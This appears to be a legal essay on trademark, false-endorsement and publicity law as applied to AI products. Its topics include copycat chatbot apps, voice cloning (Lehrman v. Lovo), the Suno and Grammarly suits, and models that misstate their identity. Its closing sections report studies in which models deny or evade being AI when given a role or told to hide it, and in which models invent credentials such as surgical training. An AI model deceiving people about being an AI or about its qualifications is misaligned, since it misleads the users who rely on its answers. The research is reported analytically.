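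By February 2026 OpenAI had decided not to use the name, but Judge Thompson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California still granted a longer injunction in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc.* (2026). She was not convinced that the decision was permanent, partly because OpenAI's lawyers had not explained whether their client was connected to an obscure company that had applied for similar marks.

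IYO supported its motion with a survey showing 62.3% total confusion and 24% net. This means about 38% of the control group also gave "confused" answers, so most of the 62.3% was background noise. OpenAI objected that the survey had left out OpenAI's name and that more than 35% of the test respondents had household incomes below $50,000, though IYO's device costs $999. Thompson declined to settle these objections before trial and gave the actual-confusion factor only slight weight. The parties' deadline for exchanging evidence was December 4, 2026.

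Gemini Data, a San Francisco company that sells AI tools to businesses, sued Google in September 2024 after Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini. Gemini Data had already registered the name, and said the trademark office had refused Google's application for that reason. There appears to be no ruling yet on whether customers are confused. The emerging trademark disputes listed in Law360's *IP Notebook* include one over Google's efforts to expand the Gemini brand.

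### Copycat apps and sites

Copycat AI products usually make it clear which brand they are imitating. In 2023 the security company Sophos described phone apps that charged people for chatbots resembling ChatGPT, which was free online. One was called "Chat GBT", and its iPhone version cost $6 a week after a short trial. That November Google sued unidentified people who had advertised a fake downloadable version of Bard on Facebook. The real Bard ran in a web browser, and the fake one stole people's social-media logins.

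New releases attract imitators quickly. OpenAI launched its Sora app in the autumn of 2025 by invitation only. TechCrunch reported that more than a dozen other apps with Sora in their names had appeared in Apple's App Store. Together they had about 300,000 downloads, some from before the launch.

The fake Bard is a plain case of passing off, though a judgment against anonymous thieves may be hard to enforce. Some paid chatbot apps have a better defence, because they do send users' questions to OpenAI's models through its API and can truthfully say that they use GPT. In 2024 the trademark office refused to register "GPT" for OpenAI, finding that the term describes a type of model. But an app that calls itself "Chat GBT" and copies ChatGPT's icon goes well beyond saying which model it uses.

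Free trials also make it hard to say when the confusion ends. Suppose someone searches an app store for ChatGPT, installs a lookalike, and realises the mistake the next day. They have paid nothing, so this looks like initial-interest confusion. If they forget to cancel, they start paying a few days later, even though they are no longer confused. Amazon won against MTM because its search results showed the makers' real names. An app store's results can't protect shoppers in the same way when the app's name and icon are misleading.

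## Imitating authors, voices and styles

Fake ChatGPT apps use a company's name. AI products can also use a person's name, a recognisable voice or face, or a style, and American law treats these three very differently.

Most disputes involve two kinds of claim. A false endorsement claim under section 43(a) requires that consumers are likely to be confused about whether a person approves of a product. The right of publicity, which exists only in state law, lets people control commercial uses of their identity and usually doesn't require confusion. A cereal company that prints an actor's photograph above the words "not endorsed by this actor" might defeat the federal claim but still lose on the state claim.

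| What the product copies | False endorsement | Right of publicity | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name | Yes, if buyers would think the person is involved | Yes, in most states, for commercial uses | No |
| A voice or face | Sometimes | Often, depending on the state | Only a particular recording or picture |
| A style | Rarely | Generally not | Only if the output also copies protected expression |

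### Midler and Waits

Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler to perform "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial, and her agent refused. The agency, which had a licence for the song, then hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The commercial didn't name Midler or show her face.

In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit let Bette Midler sue over a commercial in which another singer imitated her voice. Copyright did not protect her voice, because a voice is not a written or recorded work. California's publicity statute did not apply, because the commercial used the other singer's own voice. The court relied on California's judge-made law, holding that an advertiser may not deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

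In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld jury findings of voice misappropriation and false endorsement over a Doritos advertisement that imitated Tom Waits, who refused on principle to do commercials. Frito-Lay's agency had hired a singer who performed Waits's songs with his own band and could copy Waits's gravelly voice. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for taking his voice, plus $100,000 for false endorsement. The Ninth Circuit removed the $100,000 because it compensated him twice for the same harm. The trial judge had told the jury that the imitation had to be good enough to make people who knew Waits's voice believe they were hearing him, and that copying some features of his singing was not enough.

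### Lehrman v. Lovo

Voice-cloning software makes this kind of imitation cheap, and it can imitate people who aren't famous. In 2019 and 2020, anonymous customers on the freelance site Fiverr hired two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, to read scripts, paying Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. At Lehrman's request, his customer guaranteed that the recordings would be used only for the customer's research project. Sage's customer told her that her recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay inside the company.

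The customers were allegedly working for Lovo, which sells software that reads text aloud. In 2023 the two actors heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. The narrator was a Lovo voice named "Kyle Snow". Lovo also offered its subscribers a clone of Sage's voice under the name "Sally Coleman".

In *Opinion and Order*, Oetken (2025) ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss the actors' suit. Lovo argued that the Lanham Act does not protect voices and that neither actor was a celebrity. Oetken rejected both arguments, reasoning that a voice can identify a person just as a picture can, and that a plaintiff needs only enough recognition for consumers to be confused.

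The false-endorsement claim failed anyway, because Oetken thought that a voice actor's voice is mainly the product itself, not a sign of where it comes from. He compared the case to one about a baseball calendar with photographs of Babe Ruth. Everyone recognised Ruth, but the photographs showed buyers what was in the calendar, not who had published or approved it. Oetken also imagined a newcomer who happens to sound like Lehrman. Because the Lanham Act doesn't require intent, the actors' theory would let Lehrman sue the newcomer.

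The newcomer is a good reason for caution, but the example differs from Lovo's case, because Lovo allegedly built Kyle Snow from Lehrman's own recordings. The line between a voice that identifies someone and a voice that is a product is also hard to apply. Oetken cites a 2008 case in which another appeals court accepted that a famous football broadcaster's voice could be protected, and broadcasters, like Lehrman, speak for a living. Lovo used Kyle Snow in its own advertisements, and a client who recognised Lehrman there might well assume that he had agreed to work with the company. False endorsement covers that sort of mistake. Oetken did not need to decide whether anyone would make it, because he found no protectable mark.

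The false-advertising claim failed partly because Lovo openly sold the voices as clones. The actors also objected that Lovo falsely promised customers "all commercial rights", but Oetken followed the logic of *Dastar* and held that a licence is not one of a product's characteristics.

Most of the copyright claims failed too. Federal law lets anyone make a new recording that imitates the sounds in an old one, and Lovo's software was producing new sentences. Sage kept a claim over a clip of her real recording that Lovo had played to investors. Oetken dismissed the claim that Lovo had infringed copyright by training its model on the recordings, because the actors had not explained what training involves, but he let them try again. Lovo's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed that September, argues against the new version of this claim. The court does not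 seem to have ruled on it.

The actors did much better under state law. Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law forbid using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that these sections could not cover digital replicas of living people because the state had passed a separate law in 2021 on replicas of the dead. Oetken disagreed, since New York's highest court had held that a computer-generated image can count as someone's portrait. Giving the clones invented names did not protect Lovo either. Plaintiffs normally have one year to sue after first publication, but Oetken thought the period might restart when the software produces new recordings.

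The breach-of-contract claim and the claims under New York's consumer-protection law survived. That law has no rule like the one that defeated the Lanham Act claim about commercial rights. Lovo had promised paying subscribers that they could use the voices commercially, even though using them without the actors' consent could get the subscribers sued. The only consumer deception that Oetken let the actors pursue therefore concerned what subscribers were buying, and it did not depend on anyone mistaking Kyle Snow for Lehrman.

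### Suno and musicians' names

On August 31, 2026, Jason Isbell, a country and rock songwriter with six Grammys, and three other musicians filed a proposed class action in Boston against Suno, which generates songs from written prompts. They are suing over how Suno responds to their names, and the suit makes no copyright claim, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno*.

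The musicians' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) reports the results of prompting Suno with only a musician's name. "Guy Forsyth", the name of a Texas blues musician and plaintiff, produced a blues-rock song titled "Guy Forsyth", with a picture of a smoky room. "Ed Calle", the name of a Florida saxophonist and plaintiff, produced two Latin jazz songs titled "Ed Calle", with artwork showing a saxophone among palm trees. The plaintiffs say this proves Suno's model stores musicians' identities under their names. Suno has said that it doesn't use artists' names as a category of training data and that its filters block them as prompts. The plaintiffs call the filters a pretext.

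The plaintiffs' examples vary in strength. A "swampy mid-tempo shuffle" describes a lot of blues-rock, and a court could see it as a genre rather than Forsyth's identity. The allegation about Buddy Guy, the Chicago blues guitarist, comes closer to *Midler* because the plaintiffs say that the generated vocals resemble his timbre and phrasing, though Guy isn't a plaintiff. Using a musician's name as a song's title is probably the easiest part to attack, since publicity law covers names directly.

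Confusion would be hard to prove here, because someone who types "Guy Forsyth" into a song generator knows that Forsyth didn't record the result. This may be why the musicians rely on publicity laws and an Illinois law on biometric data. A listener who later finds the song on a streaming service, titled "Guy Forsyth", could easily be misled, but the musicians say their case concerns Suno's own conduct, not what its users do.

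### Grammarly's expert reviewers

The writing software Grammarly used people's names more openly. In August 2025 it added a tool called Expert Review for customers paying $12 a month. According to the journalist Julia Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the tool displayed the messages "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Advice such as "Sharpen the opening" appeared under her name. The tool also used the names of the novelist Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* reports that it included little-known academics too, and that none of the people named seem to have been asked for permission.

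Angwin learned of this from another journalist's article and sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in New York on March 11, 2026, on behalf of everyone whose name the tool had used without consent. She relies on the publicity laws of New York and California rather than section 43(a). She alleges that Grammarly wanted customers to think the experts were involved, which a false-endorsement claim would require, but under New York's statute she doesn't have to prove it, so a disclaimer is less useful to the company. ClaimDepot's *Grammarly class action claims AI feature used journalists' names without consent* (2026) quotes a disclaimer denying any affiliation or endorsement.

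If confusion did matter, the exact wording would be important. In 1992 the Second Circuit ruled on the film *The Lawnmower Man*, which took very little from a Stephen King short story. The court barred the producers from calling it "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man" but let them say that it was "based upon" his story. Grammarly labelled its detailed suggestions as "inspired" by the expert, which resembles the permitted credit, but "Finding experts to review your piece" sounds much more like a person reading the draft.

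Grammarly withdrew the tool, but Angwin writes in her newsletter, *Updates from Julia*, that the company promised to fight the suit. Judge John Koeltl has the case. As of June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) listed no developments after the filing.

### Likeness statutes

The United States has no general federal right of publicity, so the Suno plaintiffs invoke the laws of fourteen states and Puerto Rico, including Tennessee, where Isbell lives. Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) took effect in July 2024 and added voices to the state's existing publicity law. Its definition of a voice includes simulations, which California's statute did not cover in Midler.

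The ELVIS Act also applies to companies that supply software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular, identifiable person's voice or likeness without permission. Kyle Snow would fit this description fairly well. Suno would have a reasonable defence, because its software makes songs of every kind and most of its users presumably never type a musician's name.

The NO FAKES bill would create a federal right covering highly realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. People could license the right but not sell it outright during their lifetime, and platforms would have to remove unauthorised replicas when notified. The bill exempts news, documentaries and parody. It does not cover styles, or names on their own, so it would do little for Angwin. Members of both houses of Congress reintroduced it in April 2025. It does not seem to have passed, and it will lapse if Congress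 doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

China already has a national rule in its Civil Code, which has been in force since 2021. The Code forbids forging a person's likeness with information technology and extends its protection of likenesses to voices. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied the Code to facts much like Lehrman's. A media company had recorded a voice actor, surnamed Yin, and passed the recordings to a software company, which turned them into a text-to-speech voice. The court held that owning the copyright in the recordings did not include permission to clone her voice, and that the law protected the synthetic voice because listeners could recognise it as hers. It awarded her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000.

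### Books under a living author's name

Anyone can put an author's name on a book and use a language model to write the text, whereas cloning a voice requires recordings. In August 2023 Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, found about half a dozen books on Amazon under her name that she hadn't written. She thought AI had generated them, partly because they resembled the answers a chatbot gave when she asked it about her subjects. Amazon first asked whether she had trademarked her name. She hadn't, and Amazon closed her complaint. It removed the books after she wrote about them publicly.

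Registration was the wrong test under section 43(a). A false byline is clearly passing off if buyers know the author's name. Friedman sells books and advice to writers, so a customer looking for her work could easily have bought one of the fakes. An author with few readers would have more trouble proving that buyers recognize the name. In New York, such an author could rely on the Civil Rights Law, which protects names whether or not they are well known.

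Books sold beside an author's work, with the author's name in the title, are harder to challenge legally. When the technology journalist Kara Swisher published her memoir in early 2024, apparently AI-generated biographies of her appeared next to it on Amazon. A biography has to name its subject, which nominative fair use generally allows. Buyers may be mistaken only about the book's quality, and trademark law offers little help with that.

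Amazon's self-publishing rules forbid titles that refer to other authors or their books without authorisation. Since September 2023 they have also required publishers to tell Amazon when AI generated a book's text, images or translation, but not when it only helped with editing. Amazon didn't show these disclosures to shoppers when the rule took effect, so the rule doesn't work as a label. That month Amazon also limited publishers to three new titles a day, which makes it slower to flood the shop with fakes but wouldn't stop a single fake under Friedman's name.

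### Why "in the style of" is usually lawful

It is usually lawful to ask a chatbot for a story in a novelist's style and keep the result or publish it under one's own name. Copyright does not protect a style as such. Geddes (2024), in *AI Liability for Intellectual Property Harms*, quotes a court's example: Picasso may own the copyright in his Cubist portrait of three women, but anyone else may paint three women in a Cubist manner. She adds that copyright protects individual works, while a style usually emerges only across many. A close imitation can still infringe if it copies enough wording or composition from a particular work.

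Trademark law has a similar limit. Buyers who see a book described as "in the style of Agatha Christie" can tell that Christie didn't write it, and using her name this way would usually be nominative fair use.

The argument for liability is that a close enough imitation can mislead people without using a name. Waits's name wasn't in the Doritos commercial, yet listeners thought of him at once. A label such as "in the style of" is also easily lost when people forward the text. Even if the label remains, readers may assume that the imitation is authorised, because they know that estates sometimes commission new novels about a dead author's detective or spy.

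The argument's weak point is that prose doesn't usually identify its author as quickly as a voice does. A few sung words were enough to suggest Waits, but most readers could not name a novelist from an unsigned page and normally look at the cover to find out. Liability for resemblance alone would also catch human writers who have honestly absorbed an author's habits, like the newcomer in Oetken's example. It makes more sense to look for something beyond resemblance that indicates source, such as a false byline, a copied cover design or an advertisement that hints at the author's involvement.

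### Whether people can tell

Experiments show that AI can now imitate good writers closely. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025) asked writers from creative-writing programmes and three AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 159 readers, some experts and some not, compared the passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

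When the models worked only from instructions and examples in the prompt, the experts strongly preferred the human imitations. The odds ratio for faithfulness to the author's style was 0.16, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour the humans. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on individual authors' complete works. The experts' preference reversed, with odds ratios of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for writing quality. The best AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

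These results are important for copyright, where a court may ask whether AI text competes with the books it was trained on. They are much weaker evidence about confusion. The human passages were imitations too, so the readers were choosing the better imitation. Readers can enjoy a pastiche of a novelist while knowing it is one, and nobody asked these readers whether the author had written or approved the passages.

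In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) came closer to testing confusion about source. They showed 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style, and asked which a human had written. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. But most were not experts in poetry, and they saw the poems without a publisher, cover or price. A court would care about potential buyers of the poet's books who see the poem as a seller presents it.

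The evidence on voices bears more directly on the law. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, who was Getty's technical expert in London, cloned real people's voices with commercial software. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a clone as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Nadine Lavan and colleagues found that people took 58% of cloned voices for human, compared with 62% of real voices and 41% of synthetic voices not modelled on one person.

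The 80% figure is more useful for a case like Waits's, which depended on whose voice people thought they were hearing. Whether they could tell a human from a machine would not have mattered, since the Doritos singer was human. But listeners in the experiment heard the two recordings together, as in a Squirt survey, whereas someone who hears an advertisement has to recognise the speaker from memory. That is easy with a famous singer, but most listeners would have no memory of Lehrman's voice, so a clone that fooled nearly everyone in a laboratory might cause very little confusion about who was endorsing the product. A survey for his case would have to question people who hire voice actors and include a control group that heard a different synthetic voice.

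## Models that misstate who they are

Like fake bylines and cloned voices, a chatbot's claims about itself can mislead people. A model asked what it is may name a competitor's product, and one playing a role may say that it is human or has a medical licence.

Self-identification is the name or maker a model gives when asked what it is. A language model can get this wrong because it has no internal label to look up. It answers "Who are you?" by producing a plausible continuation, much as Cohere's model did when asked for newspaper articles. What is plausible depends on the text its developer trained it on and on any system prompt.

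### How often models give a wrong name

In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), Li, Zhuang and colleagues made an early count of models that misstate their identity. They collected identity questions from the internet, used a language model to reword them and expand the set to 77, and put them to 27 models. They also questioned models from English-speaking countries in Chinese and Chinese models in English. Seven models (25.93%) gave a wrong identity.

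That figure covers several kinds of false or vague self-description. Of the errors, 63% concerned who had created the model, and almost none were outright claims to be another named model. Questioning of each model stopped at its first error, so the results show which models can make these errors but not how often they do. The counts are also slightly inconsistent, with two affected proprietary models in the text and three in a table.

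Two larger sweeps in 2026 used OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes prompts to models from many companies.

| Test | Models | Answers per model | Models that erred at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 27 | Up to 77 questions, ending at the first error | 7 (26%) |
| Sweep of March 2026 | 102 | 56 | 36 or 38 (about 36%) |
| Sweep of August 2026 | 190 | 320 | About 60% |

The write-up of the March sweep gives both 36 and 38. The higher number fits its statement that 64 models always identified themselves correctly.

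The last column rises partly because the tests got longer. If a model gives a wrong name in 0.5% of its answers, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of catching it at least once is about 24% in 56 answers and 80% in 320. With enough questions, nearly every model would make the list.

In the August sweep, the median model gave a wrong name in under 1% of its answers, but 8% of all answers gave one because a few models erred very often. One of them, Perceptron Mk1, gave a wrong name 88% of the time. In March the worst were DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, at 77%, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 39%. The March figures also count wrong names that appeared only in a model's written-out reasoning and not in its answer.

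Models misstated their names much more often in some languages than in others. In the August sweep, English questions produced the fewest wrong names and Japanese questions the most. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 erred only in Chinese, whereas Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often erred in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese. In March, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in answer to one Chinese question and DeepSeek in answer to another. Errors probably vary by language because developers teach a model its name mainly in the languages they expect its customers to use.

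Some models usually give the same wrong name, while others give many different ones. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude at least 95% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave more than a dozen names, each in fewer than half of its errors.

### Hidden prompts and leading questions

In both sweeps, the testers asked their questions without a system prompt, but the companies that host models sometimes insert instructions that testers can't see, such as a line giving the assistant a name. That line can make a model give the right name when it would otherwise give a wrong one, or the reverse. To check for added text, the August testers sent only the word "hi" and looked at how many tokens the host counted. More than about ten meant that someone had added text. They removed 58 of 238 models this way, then added ten that they ran themselves. The March testers dropped 25.

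Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* that GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, accessed through their APIs, would say they were Claude 2.0 when asked which version of Claude they were. The researchers then added one line telling each model either its true name or a false one, and had GPT-4o pair pronouns such as "I" and "they" with GPT or Gemini. Its pairings were consistent with being GPT 98% of the time when it was told its true name, and 6% of the time when it was told it was Gemini.

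A leading question misled GPT-4o. The August sweep tested such questions separately by asking each model whether it was one of ten rivals. Models said yes most readily to "Are you Qwen?", and almost none said they were Mistral or Llama.

Most consumers never see models in the condition the sweeps tested, because the ChatGPT and Claude apps supply a system prompt with the right name. Wrong names are more likely to reach programmers who use an API directly, or visitors to small websites that run an open-weight model without instructions about its identity.

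Models misstate their identity far more often when asked indirectly. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) hid the question in stories, puzzles and pictures, and followed up to three times when a model avoided answering. Across 16 models, the share of conversations containing a direct false claim ranged from 0% to 82%, with MiniMax-M2.5 the highest. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because stories encourage models to make things up. A language model also made all the final judgments, and the researchers found that it did not always distinguish direct claims from hedged ones.

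### Why it happens

A model that learns from the web how AI assistants talk mostly learns how ChatGPT talks, because the web is full of text about ChatGPT, including chat logs that people have posted. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that the text used to train OLMo-3, an open model, contained 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek. Before any training as an assistant, the largest OLMo-3 model tested called itself GPT in 25.6% of answers to identity questions and Claude in 4%.

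Developers correct this by training the model on its own name, some more thoroughly than others. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. They questioned the models in ways designed to make them abandon their stated identities. The largest Qwen 2.5 base model falsely identified itself as another known model in about 21% of attempts, and the instruction-trained version never did. For Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the rate fell from 29% to 8%.

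Developers can quickly fix a model that misstates its identity. In one early case, iFlytek's Spark appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it, and people suspected iFlytek of repackaging ChatGPT. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every identity question with the same correct paragraph. In Krishna and Jain's test, direct false claims fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. They suspect that stronger identity training caused these drops but could not confirm it.

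Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the explanation that gets the most attention. If those outputs include sentences such as "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic", the new model may learn to repeat them. Anthropic has publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale.

### Does a wrong name prove distillation?

A company that distils a rival's model can easily delete the rival's name from the training data first. The OLMo-3 experiment tested whether this stops the new model from identifying itself as the rival. The experimenters collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several well-known models and dropped any that mentioned a model or an AI company. They then trained OLMo-3 further on each model's answers, with human-written answers as a control, and asked every resulting version 22 identity questions, eight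 times each.

After training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, OLMo-3 called itself Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after training on human answers. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the rate at which it called itself GPT from 45.5% to 70.5%. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect. The experimenters think OLMo-3 had already learned from the web to associate Claude's writing style with its name, so learning to imitate the style also led it to use the name. When they rewrote Claude's answers in "caveman" English and repeated the test on three other models, the effect nearly vanished in two of them.

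Deleting names therefore doesn't reliably hide distillation, but a wrong name is also poor proof of it. In the same experiment, OLMo-3 called itself GPT 45.5% of the time after training only on human answers and 70.5% of the time after training on GPT-4o's. That is only about 1.5 times as often, so "I'm GPT" is weak evidence of distillation. "I'm Claude" is much better evidence, because it was about 19 times as likely after training on Claude's answers (52.8% versus 2.8%). However, newer models may call themselves Claude more often even without distillation, because the web text they learn from contains more of Claude's writing. Each version of the experiment also ran only once.

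Even when a model gives the wrong name because of distillation, the name doesn't show how much distillation took place, since 1,000 answers were enough to produce it. A correct name doesn't rule out distillation either, because later training can suppress the wrong one. The experimenters conclude that answers to direct identity questions are weak evidence of distillation.

There are also errors that nobody would attribute to copying. In the August sweep, one OpenAI model produced Chinese text naming Anthropic as its developer, and another produced French text inviting the user to call it Google Assistant.

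Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar evidence. Lee and colleagues treat false identities as a sign of distillation. Li and colleagues blame hallucination, because the models that misidentified themselves used words in different proportions from the models they claimed to be. That comparison can reasonably rule out a simple resale of ChatGPT, but not partial distillation, since a model that learned some of its answers from ChatGPT could still write differently overall. Records of who sent which prompts are more useful than a chatbot's statements about itself because they are much more specific. In its accusation of distillation, for example, Anthropic cites about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

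### Kimi K3 and Claude

Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, gave researchers a chance to test whether other differences accompany a wrong name. On July 17, 2026, with no system prompt, K3 called itself Kimi six times out of ten and Claude four times. Three days later it called itself Kimi every time, presumably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers.

The researchers reasoned that if K3 had learned Claude as a separate character, the instruction "You are Claude" should bring that character out. K3 adopted the name only five times in ten, and its behaviour hardly changed. In scenarios that offered a reward for lying, it lied in about 1% of trials with or without the instruction. It didn't sound like Claude either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its responses, while K3 did so in 11%, whichever name it had.

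GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, named itself correctly ten times out of ten. But when told that it was Claude, it gave uncensored answers to 85% of politically sensitive questions about China, up from 17%, and used Claude's characteristic phrases more than three times as often. Part of the change in censorship was not specific to Claude, since telling GLM that its developer was in the West had a similar effect. Still, GLM had something closer to a separate Claude character, which the model that had called itself Claude lacked.

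The researchers suggest that any Claude material in K3's training blended into its ordinary personality. K3 may also have picked up little more than the name. In a separate test, when the tester wrote the start of K3's answer, K3 continued with dated version codes for Claude that real Claude models do not give for themselves. Programmers use such codes to call Claude through its API, so some of K3's training text may have been about Claude rather than by it.

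The name a model gives users is a bad guide to the product. The OLMo-3 experimenters also trained a large Qwen model until it called itself Claude 40% of the time. It still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers, while the real Claude called the island's status contested.

### Is "I'm Claude" trademark infringement?

Suppose a Chinese company offers a free chatbot on its own website. A visitor in New York asks what it is and reads that it is Claude, made by Anthropic. This looks like passing off, but whether it infringes Anthropic's trademark depends on who is making the statement, whether it is a use in commerce, and whether enough people would believe it.

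The company could argue that nobody there wrote the misstatement. Stability AI's similar argument about Getty's watermarks failed in London, and the argument is weaker here because the company trained the model and could usually correct the name with one line in a system prompt. If an independent website runs the company's open-weight model, the website operator controls that line and is the more obvious defendant.

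Use in commerce is also easier to show than it was for the newspapers suing Cohere. McMahon accepted that a free trial promotes a paid service, so a name that appears in the trial can count. "I'm Claude" refers to the service the company offers, while a newspaper's name in an answer refers to an article. This also helps with *Dastar*, because the false statement is about the origin of the service itself, not of creative content inside it. Infringement doesn't require intent, though the company could fairly argue that it had no motive, since it advertises under its own name and gains nothing when its chatbot uses a competitor's.

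Confusion is harder to show. A visitor who went looking for Kimi, sees Kimi's logo on the page and has a Kimi account is unlikely to conclude that Anthropic runs the website. Programmers who chose a model by name from a list are even less likely to. The product's own branding protects against confusion much better here than Cohere's name did in the case of fake articles, because it directly contradicts the chatbot's claim about its identity.

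A site's branding doesn't always correct a chatbot's false claim about who made it. Many AI products carry one company's brand and run on another company's model, so if Kimi says it is Claude, a sensible visitor could conclude that it runs on Claude under licence. That is confusion about affiliation, which also worried Judge Lee in the Cameo case. On a small website with no familiar brand, the chatbot's answer may be the only clue to who made the model.

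Anthropic would also have trouble showing that many people were misled, because most models give a wrong name in fewer than one in a hundred answers to an identity question, and most users presumably never ask. A model like K3, which said it was Claude in four of ten tries, would be a better target for a claim, at least for the days before the error disappeared. A false-advertising claim seems less promising because each answer goes to only one person.

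Li and colleagues surveyed 208 people who use language models, describing cases in which a model misstated its identity. About 49% said this would make them disappointed with the model's developer, and 30% thought the cause was probably plagiarism of another model. A false self-identification reduced the total number of tasks respondents would still use the model for by 36%, compared with 14% for an arithmetic mistake. But respondents already knew that the name was wrong, so the survey measured damage to the developer's own reputation, not confusion. A confusion survey would show people a branded chat page where the model says it is Claude, with an invented name in the control version, and ask whose model it was.

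No court appears to have decided a trademark claim over a model that misnamed itself by accident. Developers have good reasons to fix the error, and it would probably be gone by the time a case reached a judge. A seller may instead deliberately serve a cheaper model under a better one's name. Fingerprinting, which identifies a model from patterns in its answers, can help expose this.

### Chatbots that do not admit to being AI

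Some people want to know only whether they are talking to a person. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how often models tell them. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) found that models often disclose that they are AI under neutral instructions, much less often when playing a role, and almost never when a system prompt tells them not to.

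The Institute's later benchmark, *RealityTest* (2026), used questions from real people. Its researchers described situations such as a customer-service chat or an online date to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. People asked directly in only 31% of the answers. In others, they asked about the speaker's life, suggested a video call or tried to trick the AI into revealing itself.

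The researchers then gave 17 text models a role, such as a bank's customer-service agent, with no instruction about disclosure, and asked them the direct questions. Depending on the model, they plainly said they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, while Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed 66% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 52%. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and its newer GPT-5.1 86%. Google's models were among the lowest. Six speech models did worse overall, with rates between 10% and 57%. The researchers counted evasive replies as failures to disclose, so the remaining answers weren't all lies.

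The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, so a person who asks twice in different words may get different answers. A single instruction to hide the truth pushed even the best models below 30%.

Gausen and colleagues argue that honesty about being an AI should be part of the model itself. A business can leave a label off its website, but it can't easily remove a habit that the developer has trained into the model. The proposal is that the model should disclose only when someone sincerely asks, which would spare users of companion apps constant, unwanted reminders. A chatbot could still answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which concerns a role, but not to "Are you a human?", which concerns a fact. This distinction seems sensible, although the Institute's own results show that current models don't yet keep to it when a system prompt pushes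 against it.

The developers' published rules make a similar distinction. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets businesses give Claude another name and personality, and lets Claude decline to say which model a product runs on, but Claude should not deny being Claude, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not lie to users, but staying in character doesn't count as lying when the user has asked for the role. Opus 4.6's 66% disclosure rate shows that many people who ask a direct question won't get a clear reply, but it doesn't by itself show that Claude breaks Anthropic's rule, since an evasive answer is not a denial.

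### False credentials

A model told to play a professional, such as a doctor, may also invent the training that goes with the role. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave 16 open-weight models a neutral instruction, no instruction, or one of four professional roles. The models were then asked how they had acquired their knowledge, along with three related questions. They acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers without a professional role, but in an average of 36.2% with one.

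On the first question, models playing a financial adviser acknowledged being AI in 35.4% of answers, but models playing a neurosurgeon did so in only 3.8%. Some of the models playing neurosurgeons described medical school, a residency and thousands of operations. This was partly because their instructions described them as renowned surgeons with 25 years of experience. Diep tried only one wording for each role, so the gap may be due as much to the wording as to the profession.

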